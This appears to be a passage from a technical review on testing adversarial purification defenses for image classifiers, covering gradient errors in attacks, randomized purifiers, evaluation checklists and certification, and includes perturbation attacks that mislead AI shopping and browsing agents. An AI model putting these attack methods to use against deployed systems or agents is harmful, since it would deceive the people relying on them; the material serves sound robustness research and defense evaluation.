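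Researchers have continued to base strong claims on weaker tests. In *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, Chen and Lu (2025) report state-of-the-art results on ImageNet for a purifier trained on CIFAR-10, but only under attacks that don't take the purifier into account. They cite DISCO's "acceptable" robust accuracy as support for their training method, although the 2023 attack had already reduced that accuracy to zero.

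### More accurate gradients in DiffBreak

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found errors even in attacks meant to use exact gradients. Rounding could make the denoiser run at slightly different time steps on the backward pass than on the forward pass. For purifiers such as GDMP, the code also left out part of the gradient that passes through the guidance to the input.

They corrected these errors and re-tested the purifiers on 256 images per dataset. When they scored each attacked CIFAR-10 image on a single random purification, DiffPure kept 48.05% accuracy, compared with 62.11% in the best earlier test they cite, and GDMP kept 19.53%. They also counted an attack as successful if any of ten purifications gave a wrong label, which models an attacker who can resubmit an image. DiffPure's accuracy was then 17.2% and GDMP's was 7.0%. A majority vote over ten purifications raised these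 figures to 39.5% and 16.8%.

MimicDiffusion's robust accuracy fell the most. It generates its output from pure noise and uses the suspect image only to guide the denoising. Its developers had reported about 92%. With the missing gradients restored, its accuracy was 2.7% to 4.3% when a single misclassified purification counted as a success for the attacker, and 26% to 28% under a majority vote.

The cause closely resembles the problem with Defense-GAN, which also starts from random codes and uses the image only through the gradient of a distance, ‖G(z) − x‖². To differentiate such a process, an attacker needs the derivative of a gradient, which standard software doesn't compute by default. MimicDiffusion's original tests therefore lacked a meaningful gradient, a mistake unrelated to the quality of its much better image generator.

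### Why an attacker can steer the purifier

Diffusion purifiers do have a stronger theoretical argument than Defense-GAN. With a perfect denoiser, purifying x would produce the image u with a probability proportional to

p(u) · exp( −α‖u − x‖² / (2(1 − α)) ),

where p(u) is the density of u among natural images. The purifier would therefore return natural images close to x and almost never an unnatural one.

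Kassis and colleagues point out that a real denoiser is a neural network with exploitable errors. At each step, its output depends on the current image, which depends on the attacker's input. By backpropagating the classifier's loss through all the steps, attackers learn how to change the input so that the denoiser produces an image the classifier mislabels. The attack can work even if the denoiser removes the original adversarial noise, because the denoiser can introduce a new harmful change.

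The paper presents this as a theorem in which the attack optimizes the denoiser's parameters at every step. The network's weights stay fixed, but the theorem treats the denoiser's dependence on its input as if it were a change in parameters, which helps explain the gradient's direction. The theorem doesn't predict how often an attack will succeed within a given budget, so the evidence that diffusion purifiers are weak comes from the experiments.

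Even a perfect denoiser would leave an opening. Suppose A and B are two natural images that the purifier might return, and the classifier labels A correctly and B incorrectly. By the formula above, adding a change δ to x multiplies the odds of getting B instead of A by

exp( (α / (1 − α)) · δ·(B − A) ).

An attacker can raise these odds by choosing a change that points from A toward B. More noise lowers α and weakens the attacker's influence on the result, but it also weakens the original image's influence. Like the adversarial examples inside Defense-GAN's range, B is an image that the purifier can plausibly produce and the classifier gets wrong.

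The attacks on realistic compression models fit this explanation. Räber and colleagues found that their perturbations followed the edges of objects and could change the texture that the decoder generated, while the reconstructed images still looked realistic to people. A realistic image can therefore still get the wrong label. These experiments did not separate the denoiser's errors from the classifier's, so the share of failures that a perfect generator would prevent is unknown.

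### FlowPure and the role of randomness

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes much of the apparent strength of diffusion purifiers to randomness. It considers an attacker who knows the random draws and concludes that the purifiers mainly evade attacks and have little ability to remove adversarial changes.

In *FlowPure*, Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) tested purifiers with and without randomness. FlowPure uses flow matching, which trains a network to move images along a path from one distribution to another. Its deterministic version learns to turn adversarial images into their clean originals, which is essentially APE-GAN's task with a newer kind of generator. The results followed the same pattern as APE-GAN's. A version trained on PGD examples scored 96.0% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 92.2% under oblivious PGD, but 1.2% when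 the attack included the purifier.

The stochastic version first adds noise, as DiffPure does, and adds more at each step. The next table gives percent accuracy under oblivious PGD and under an end-to-end attack from *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024). That attack concentrates on the random purifications that are easiest to exploit instead of averaging over all of them. "Worst of ten" counts an image as correct only if the classifier labels all ten purifications correctly.

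| CIFAR-10 purifier | Oblivious PGD, average | DiffHammer, average | DiffHammer, worst of ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FlowPure, deterministic | 92.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| FlowPure, stochastic | 88.8 | 43.1 | 21.9 |
| DiffPure | 89.1 | 40.6 | 17.7 |
| GDMP | 91.5 | 33.8 | 14.9 |
| ADBM | 89.1 | 32.4 | 13.2 |

The ranking changes almost completely between the first column and the second. *ADBM* (2024) called earlier tests of DiffPure insufficient and fine-tuned a diffusion model on adversarial noise to improve on DiffPure. Under DiffHammer, the ADBM purifier did worse than DiffPure.

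On CIFAR-100, no purifier averaged more than 16.1% under DiffHammer. Collaert and colleagues concluded that none of the methods they tested, including their own, was practical against an attacker with full access. They describe adversarial training as more effective in that setting, but they didn't test any adversarially trained classifiers.

They recommend that researchers concentrate on attackers who don't know about the purifier. But an attacker who merely suspects one can do much better. In tests by Wang and colleagues on ImageNet at 4/255, PGD on the classifier alone fooled DiffPure on 6.0% of images. Optimizing the images through a different diffusion purifier, with only three denoising steps, raised the success rate to 63.6% without any access to DiffPure. Transformations that need less computation also lose much of their benefit once the attacker takes them into account. In Lin and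 colleagues' experiments on web-browsing agents, which used only 60 pages, attacks tailored to the defense cut accuracy from 40.0% to 8.3% with JPEG and from 39.6% to 12.1% with added noise.

### Purifiers beside adversarially trained classifiers

By late 2026, the best purifiers came close to adversarial training in some CIFAR-10 tests. The next table lists results at 8/255. The attacks and classifier sizes differ, so small gaps between rows mean little.

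| System | Attack | Robust accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CARSO: purifier with an adversarially trained classifier | AutoAttack for randomized defenses | 76.1 |
| Most robust classifier in Bunzel's comparison | AutoAttack | 75.3 |
| MaskDiT purifier, fine-tuned on classification errors | PGD with exact gradients and EOT | 62.1 |
| FlowPure, stochastic | DiffHammer, average of ten | 43.1 |
| DiffPure | DiffHammer, average of ten | 40.6 |

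Most of CARSO's robustness comes from its adversarially trained classifier. The strongest evidence for purification in front of an ordinary classifier comes from the fine-tuned MaskDiT purifier, which nearly matched an adversarially trained classifier with the same architecture. Some papers report higher robustness, such as the 69.1% in *PurSAMERE*, but that figure was measured with BPDA, which has repeatedly overstated the robustness of this kind of purifier.

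The gap looks wider on ImageNet. At 4/255, the eleven robust classifiers that Räber and colleagues tested kept 58% to 71% accuracy under PGD without a purifier. DiffPure and GDMP kept 30% to 33% under the standard attack in Kassis and colleagues' experiments, even with a majority vote. The purifiers' clean accuracy was no better, at 75% to 77%, compared with 76% to 81% for the robust classifiers. But many of the robust classifiers are large modern networks, so adversarial training probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

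Wang and colleagues report results for adversarial training and diffusion purification on the same architecture, ResNet-50. A direct PGD attack at 4/255 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 32.2% of images. Their transferred attack, made without access to the purifiers, fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 behind each of five diffusion purifiers on 58% to 91% of images. The transferred attack ran for 40 steps and the direct attack for only ten, so part of the gap may come from the extra steps.

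An older comparison at the same budget was more favorable to purification. Two adversarially trained classifiers kept 33.2% and 28.0% accuracy, while high-realism CRDR with an ordinary ResNet-50 kept 35.9% after ten attack steps. But CRDR fell to 19.2% in the 400-step test, so it probably led only because the first attack was short.

These comparisons all cap the change to each pixel, and adversarial training may not help against attacks with a different kind of limit. Kassis and colleagues designed an attack that makes smooth changes across neighboring pixels and limits them with LPIPS, a measure of perceptual similarity. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet, even with a majority vote. *TARO* (2026) also reports 0% for two standard diffusion purifiers under this attack, though its own purifier did better. Putting DiffPure in front of an adversarially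 trained CIFAR-10 classifier didn't help, as accuracy was only 0.78%.

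## How to measure a purifier's robustness

DiffPure's developers reported 70.6% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, and later tests put it below 50%. The purifier hadn't changed, but the attacks had improved. Most of the work in testing a purifier therefore goes into making sure that the attack is a good one. A sound test has seven steps:

1. State the threat model.
2. Attack the purifier and the classifier as one function.
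3. Check that the attack's gradient is correct and useful.
4. Average over the purifier's random choices.
5. Run the attack until more steps stop helping.
6. Add attacks that use no gradients.
7. Count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it.

Most of these steps appear in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 checklist of errors that had spoiled earlier evaluations. The paper warns against following the list mechanically, because a useless defense could satisfy every item, while PGD adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses then known, doesn't.

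### Stating the threat model

A threat model is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, nobody can refute a claim of robustness, because the defender can always reply that a successful attack doesn't count.

For a purifier, the threat model should specify the norm, the budget, whether the attacker knows the random seed, how often the attacker may submit an image, and how the system combines several purified copies into one answer. That last detail can change the results a lot. In Lin and colleagues' November 2026 experiments with AI agents, one purifier lowered accuracy on questions about text in photographs by 10.8 points when they averaged the score over four purified copies, but by only 4.0 points when the agent took a vote among twenty.

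Any secret the defender keeps should be easy to replace and impossible to work out by querying the system. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second requirement, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

The number of attack steps doesn't belong in the threat model because, according to the checklist, few realistic attackers could run 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000.

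### Attacking the pipeline with a gradient that works

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) advises attacking the full defense, or a function close to it, with as few extra loss terms as possible. It also recommends a consistent loss, one where a higher value always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect optimizer can end on an image that the system labels correctly. The custom attack on CMAP had this problem because it raised the classifier's loss on the unpurified image.

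A simple way to check the gradient is to measure the slope directly. Hold the purifier's random draws fixed, choose a random direction v and a small distance h, and compare

[L(x + hv) − L(x − hv)] / 2h with v · ∇ₓL(x),

where L is the loss of the whole pipeline. If the two numbers disagree over many directions and several values of h, the gradient is probably wrong, or the loss is too jagged for it to mean much. Agreement shows only that the gradient is correct at that point, not that it is a good guide a short distance away.

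A tester can check whether the gradient is useful by running the same attack with the purifier weakened. This is easy when the purifier works in steps. With zero steps, accuracy under attack should fall to that of the bare classifier, which is usually close to zero. If it doesn't, the attack has a fault unrelated to purification. The tester can then add the steps back a few at a time to see where the attack begins to fail. Where exact differentiation isn't practical, BPDA is the usual alternative, preferably with more than one stand-in for the purifier.

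### Averaging over randomness

For a randomized purifier, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests first fixing one random draw and checking that the attack succeeds. If the attack fails then, randomness can't be the reason. Once it succeeds, the tester gradually restores the randomness and switches to EOT, which averages the gradient over several draws.

Using more random draws per attack step shouldn't change the result much. When Lin and colleagues raised the number from two to eight at the end of a long attack, one purifier's accuracy didn't change and another's fell by 2.5 points. They also scored the finished images on draws that the attack hadn't used. This matters because an image tuned to particular draws may fail on others, and a tester who keeps the best of many noisy attempts will count some that succeeded by luck.

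Average accuracy can also hide what a persistent attacker can do. Suppose that a purifier fails on one draw in ten for every attacked image. Its average accuracy is 90%. An attacker who submits the same image twenty times succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

Now suppose another purifier always fails on one image in ten and never on the rest. Its average accuracy is also 90%, but resubmitting an image doesn't help the attacker, whose success rate stays at 10%. A report should therefore give accuracy over repeated submissions as well as the average.

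Voting helps when the failure rate per copy is low. If the system purifies an image eleven times and takes the majority label, a 10% failure rate per copy becomes about 0.03% for the system, counting every failure as a vote for the same wrong label. But if an attacker can raise the failure rate per copy to 60%, voting raises the system's failure rate to 75%. The only way to know whether voting helps is to attack the voting system itself.

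### Running to convergence and dropping the gradient

An attack has converged when doubling the number of steps no longer raises its success rate. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at 8/255, gradient attacks generally converge in under 1,000 steps, though the 2019 checklist mentions a case that needed a million. The checklist also recommends starting from at least ten random points. Ten steps from a single start, which is common in purifier papers, can be far too few. The compression purifier CRDR kept 24% accuracy after ten steps and 6% after 400.

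Gradient-free attacks serve mainly as a check on gradient attacks. Gradient attacks use more information, so they should do better, both on average and on almost every image. Images on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds are worth examining because they may reveal what is wrong with the gradient. SPSA and the Square Attack need the classifier's scores. The Boundary Attack needs only the label, so a defense can't stop it by distorting the scores, but it may take more than 100,000 queries. At 0.68 seconds per purification, 100,000 queries to Defense-GAN would take about 19 hours for one image.

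These attacks are less effective against a random purifier because they compare the outputs for slightly different images, and the purifier adds noise to every comparison. In 2019, randomized models were the most common kind to defeat them, so their failure against a random purifier is weak evidence that it is robust.

### Scoring each image by its worst attack

Suppose that attack A fools a system on 40 of 100 images and attack B on 35, with 20 images in common. Many papers would report 60% robust accuracy, from the stronger attack. But an attacker can try both, and together they fool the system on

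40 + 35 − 20 = 55 images,

so robust accuracy is at most 45%. The tester should compute

mean over images of [ min over attacks of s ], instead of min over attacks of [ mean over images of s ],

where s is 1 if the system labels the attacked image correctly and 0 otherwise. The two separate success rates don't determine this figure. Depending on the overlap, it could be anywhere from 25% to 60%, so researchers have to record which images each attack fooled.

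The same rule prevents a common confusion between papers. *TARO* lists DiffPure at 81.4% in a table of BPDA results and at 51.3% in a table of PGD results. Only the lower figure is useful for comparing DiffPure with another defense, and it too is an upper limit on DiffPure's robustness.

### Signs that an attack has failed

Athalye and colleagues give five warning signs of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack such as FGSM succeeds more often than an iterative one. The iterative attack has probably got stuck.
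- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one, although a white-box attacker can run every black-box attack too. Defense-GAN's results on Fashion-MNIST showed this sign.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images. The Carlini-Wagner attack on Defense-GAN failed on nearly 99% of MNIST images.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more tries within the budget, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
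- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate. CMAP's accuracy under AutoAttack went up by two points when the budget doubled.

These signs are stronger evidence when present than when absent, and Athalye and colleagues say they may not catch every case. Random sampling is especially easy to pass, since a system that fails one time in a billion has a 99.9% chance of surviving a million random tries.

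Plotting accuracy against the budget covers the last sign and most of the third. The curve should fall steadily and reach the level of guessing by the time the attacker can change every pixel by 0.5, which is enough to turn any image gray. On MNIST, the median Euclidean distance from a digit to the nearest image with a different label is less than 9, so a claim of robustness beyond that distance cannot be true. If the attack looks for the smallest successful change to each image, the tester can plot the curve by sorting those distances, without running the attack again. With PGD, the tester has to repeat the attack at each budget or search for the smallest successful budget for each image.

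### Why adaptive tests still went wrong

By 2020, researchers had largely accepted that they should test defenses adaptively. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defenses tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. They then chose thirteen recent defenses from three leading conferences. Almost all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues got past every defense and found that most added no robustness.

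Breaking the thirteen defenses took no new techniques. A typical mistake in the original papers was to reuse an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defense without asking how the new defense differed. The attacks that worked were simpler than those in the original papers. Tramèr and colleagues began with something close to plain gradient descent on a suitable loss and made it more complicated only when it failed, since it is easier to see why a simple attack fails. No single attack would have broken all of the defenses, and they conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated. An AutoAttack score alone therefore isn't enough to show that a purifier is robust, even if the gradients pass through the purifier.

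Tramèr and colleagues also found that many defenses combining adversarial training with a new method were less robust than adversarial training alone, even though the papers proposing them had reported that the combination was stronger than either part. Similarly, placing CRDR in front of eleven robust classifiers made them less robust. A paper that combines a purifier with a robust classifier should therefore also report the classifier's score without the purifier, under an equally strong attack.

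One recommended attack on defenses that detect adversarial images starts with a natural image from another class. The attacker alters the input until some inner layer of the network responds to both images in the same way. InvGAN's detector, which compares features before and after purification, would be an obvious target.

### CLIPure and the missing second-order gradient

A single software setting produced the apparent record result in *CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025). CLIPure is a purifier built around CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into vectors and labels an image by finding the class whose caption vector points in the most similar direction. It leaves the pixels alone and adjusts the image's vector in ten steps. CLIPure-Cos moves the vector toward that of the unfinished caption "a photo of a", while CLIPure-Diff uses a diffusion model of CLIP's image vectors.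 On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, *CLIPure* reports accuracy under AutoAttack of 91.1% for CLIPure-Cos and 88.0% for CLIPure-Diff, compared with 71.7% for the best earlier purifier in its table.

As with Defense-GAN's search, each purification step follows a gradient, so an attack through the loop needs second-order gradients. The software library PyTorch doesn't keep the information needed to compute them unless the user turns on the create_graph option, which Zhang and colleagues had left off. The attack ran without an error but treated each step's gradient as a constant, so it didn't account for how the purifier's adjustments would change with the image.

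Zhang and colleagues later added a correction to the paper. The table shows the percent accuracy of both versions on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and the results of a separate test in *TARO*.

| Attack | CLIPure-Cos | CLIPure-Diff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AutoAttack without second-order gradients (original) | 91.1 | 88.0 |
| Square Attack, which uses no gradients (correction) | 3.3 | 74.6 |
| BPDA (correction) | – | 0.1 |
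| AutoAttack with second-order gradients (*TARO*) | 0.0 | 0.0 |

CLIP with no defense kept 4.1% accuracy under the Square Attack, so CLIPure-Cos offered no protection. Zhang and colleagues explain that its steps were so large that the vector swung back and forth, ending up near its starting direction after an even number of steps. That would also explain why the purifier barely changed clean accuracy.

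CLIPure-Diff did well against the Square Attack, but its accuracy fell to 0.1% under BPDA. Testing with the Square Attack alone would have led to another reported record for robustness. Gradient-free attacks are least reliable against defenses like this one, whose diffusion model draws fresh noise at every step.

CLIPure-Diff had appeared more robust at 4/255 than at 2/255 on a dataset of car photographs, a warning sign that Zhang and colleagues had attributed to random sampling. They acknowledge that a black-box attack, which they had not run, could have exposed the problem.

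The corrected paper is still confusing. Its abstract repeats the 91.1%, and the summary of the correction calls CLIPure-Diff "exceedingly robust" shortly after reporting the 0.1%. An older table that remains in the paper reports 94.6% for CLIPure-Diff under BPDA with EOT. Two attacks described as BPDA thus gave 94.6% and 0.1% on the same purifier, dataset and budget, so readers can learn very little from an attack's name without seeing its code.

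### A protocol for purifiers that optimize

*TARO* presents CLIPure as a case study and proposes a protocol for purifiers that run an optimization loop. The attack should cover the complete pipeline, average its gradients over random draws, and keep the second-order terms at every step of the loop. Averaging can't make up for missing second-order terms, because the average of many wrong gradients is usually still wrong.

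The paper's main results don't fully meet this standard. Its purifier TARO-2 scored 88.3% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under PGD with EOT, but that attack used a one-step approximation of the gradient through the loop. Under a version of AutoAttack that differentiated through the whole loop, TARO-2 scored 71.1% on 128 images. An older purifier, Score-Opt-O, rose from 65.0% in the first comparison to 74.2% in the second, where it beat TARO-2. The 65.0% may come from a different test. Still, the supposedly stricter attack evidently isn't stronger against every purifier, which is a good reason to run both attacks and score each image by the worse result.

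Another version, which adds a model trained on adversarial changes, kept 87.5% accuracy under the full attack, well above the accuracy of the best adversarially trained classifiers. A result this unusual needs independent testing, including with attacks that use no gradients, before anyone relies on it.

### Giving the attacker the seed

*PurSAMERE* makes its purifier deterministic. The purifier searches near the input for an image that a score model, a relative of the diffusion model, reconstructs well after adding noise. The search needs random noise, but *PurSAMERE* fixes the seed and gives it to the attacker. The attacker then no longer has to average over draws and gains nothing by submitting the same image again, so any robustness that remains can't come from lucky draws.

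On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, the purifier kept 69.1% accuracy under 20 steps of BPDA and 67.9% under a 200-step attack on 1,000 images. The paper also lists results from an earlier study, in which diffusion purifiers kept 5.0% to 39.2% when the attacker also knew their random draws.

An attacker who knows the seed is at least as strong as one who doesn't, so true robustness against the first is a lower bound on robustness against the second. The paper describes a test with a known seed as giving a reliable lower bound on accuracy under attack, but the measured 69.1% is only an upper bound on true robustness against an attacker who knows the seed, and the attack used the identity as its stand-in for the purifier. Fixing the seed also makes gradient-free attacks much more dependable, so the Square Attack or SPSA would have been an ideal check, but the paper's main experiments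 include neither.

An oblivious attack, which targets only the classifier, can rank a purifier's settings in the wrong order. In a test of three sizes for the region that the purifier searches, the smallest scored highest under PGD on the classifier alone, at 87.9%, and lowest under BPDA, at 48.2%. The largest scored lowest under PGD and highest under BPDA.

### Longer attacks and wider budgets on AI agents

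Lin and colleagues tested purifiers for an AI agent that has to pick the right product from five on a rendered shopping page. The attacker alters the photograph of one wrong product by up to 64/255 per pixel value. When the attacker didn't know about the purifier, the agent's accuracy was 87.5% with a diffusion purifier called DC-4 and 85.0% with a simpler one that uses a fixed noise level. After 60 steps of an attack with exact gradients through every denoising step, accuracy was 57.5% and 50.8%, respectively, which Lin and colleagues describe as upper bounds.

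They then checked the attack in two ways. First, they ran it for 180 steps with an added restart on 20 pages. DC-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 95.0%, but the simpler purifier's fell from 95.0% to 80.0%. The 60-step attack therefore hadn't converged against the simpler purifier, so that purifier's 50.8% accuracy is probably too high. These 20 pages were evidently much harder to attack than the full set of 60, so the drop may be a different size on the full set.

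Second, they varied the attack budget on ten pages to look for gradient masking. From 8/255 to 24/255, accuracy stayed between 70% and 80% for both purifiers. At 128/255, it fell to 30% for DC-4 and 35% for the other purifier. Accuracy above guessing at that budget would be suspicious in an ordinary classification test. Here, 30% isn't alarming, because the attacker can't alter the photograph of the right product and guessing among five products gives 20%. With only ten pages, a measured 30% could also reflect a true accuracy anywhere from about 11% to 60%, so the check rules out little beyond a complete failure of the gradient.

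### What testing cannot settle

A defender has to show that no attack works against the purifier, because an attacker needs only one that does. A set of failed attacks cannot show this, however carefully researchers choose them.

Strong attacks take a lot of compute, which limits the number of test images and makes the measured accuracy less certain. If a purifier's measured accuracy is 60%, the 95% margin of error on n images is about 1.96 · √(0.6 · 0.4/n).

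| Images tested | Margin of error (points) | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | ±8.5 | Attack through the full loop in *TARO* |
| 256 | ±6.0 | Kassis and colleagues' tests of diffusion purifiers |
| 512 | ±4.2 | Dou and colleagues' exact-gradient attack |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 | 200-step attack in *PurSAMERE* |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 | The full CIFAR-10 test set |

With 128 images, a five-point lead for one purifier over another is weak evidence that it is more robust. Incorrect gradients are a bigger problem than sampling error. Using a correct gradient changed CLIPure's result by about 90 points.

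Independent testing catches errors that developers miss, but it is rare. The 2019 checklist estimates that one paper re-evaluates earlier defenses for every ten that propose new ones. When Athalye and colleagues examined the defenses from the 2018 conference, they spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as attacking them. Releasing the code and trained models eliminates most of the rebuilding.

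A mathematical guarantee, or certificate, avoids the problem of untried attacks. One widely used method, randomized smoothing, adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If that label wins with probability p > ½ under noise of standard deviation σ, then no change shorter than

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The guarantee holds for any classifier, so a purifier can clean each noisy copy first.

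The guaranteed distances are small. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.58. A change of 8/255 to every value in a CIFAR-10 image has a length of 1.74, three times as much. Guaranteeing that distance at the same p would require σ = 0.75, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, and few images remain recognizable under that much noise. The method is also slow, because showing with 95% confidence that p is at least 0.99 takes about 300 runs that all agree. With a purifier as slow as Defense-GAN, that would take more than three minutes per image.

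*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes that a typical robustness certificate covers only a specific set of images. It also covers only the stated kind of change. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites the "Shadow Attack", which was designed to break certified defenses. A valid certificate can't fail within its own radius, so such an attack has to use changes outside that radius that are large in the chosen norm but hard to notice. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no current defense for AI systems that handle both images and text satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.
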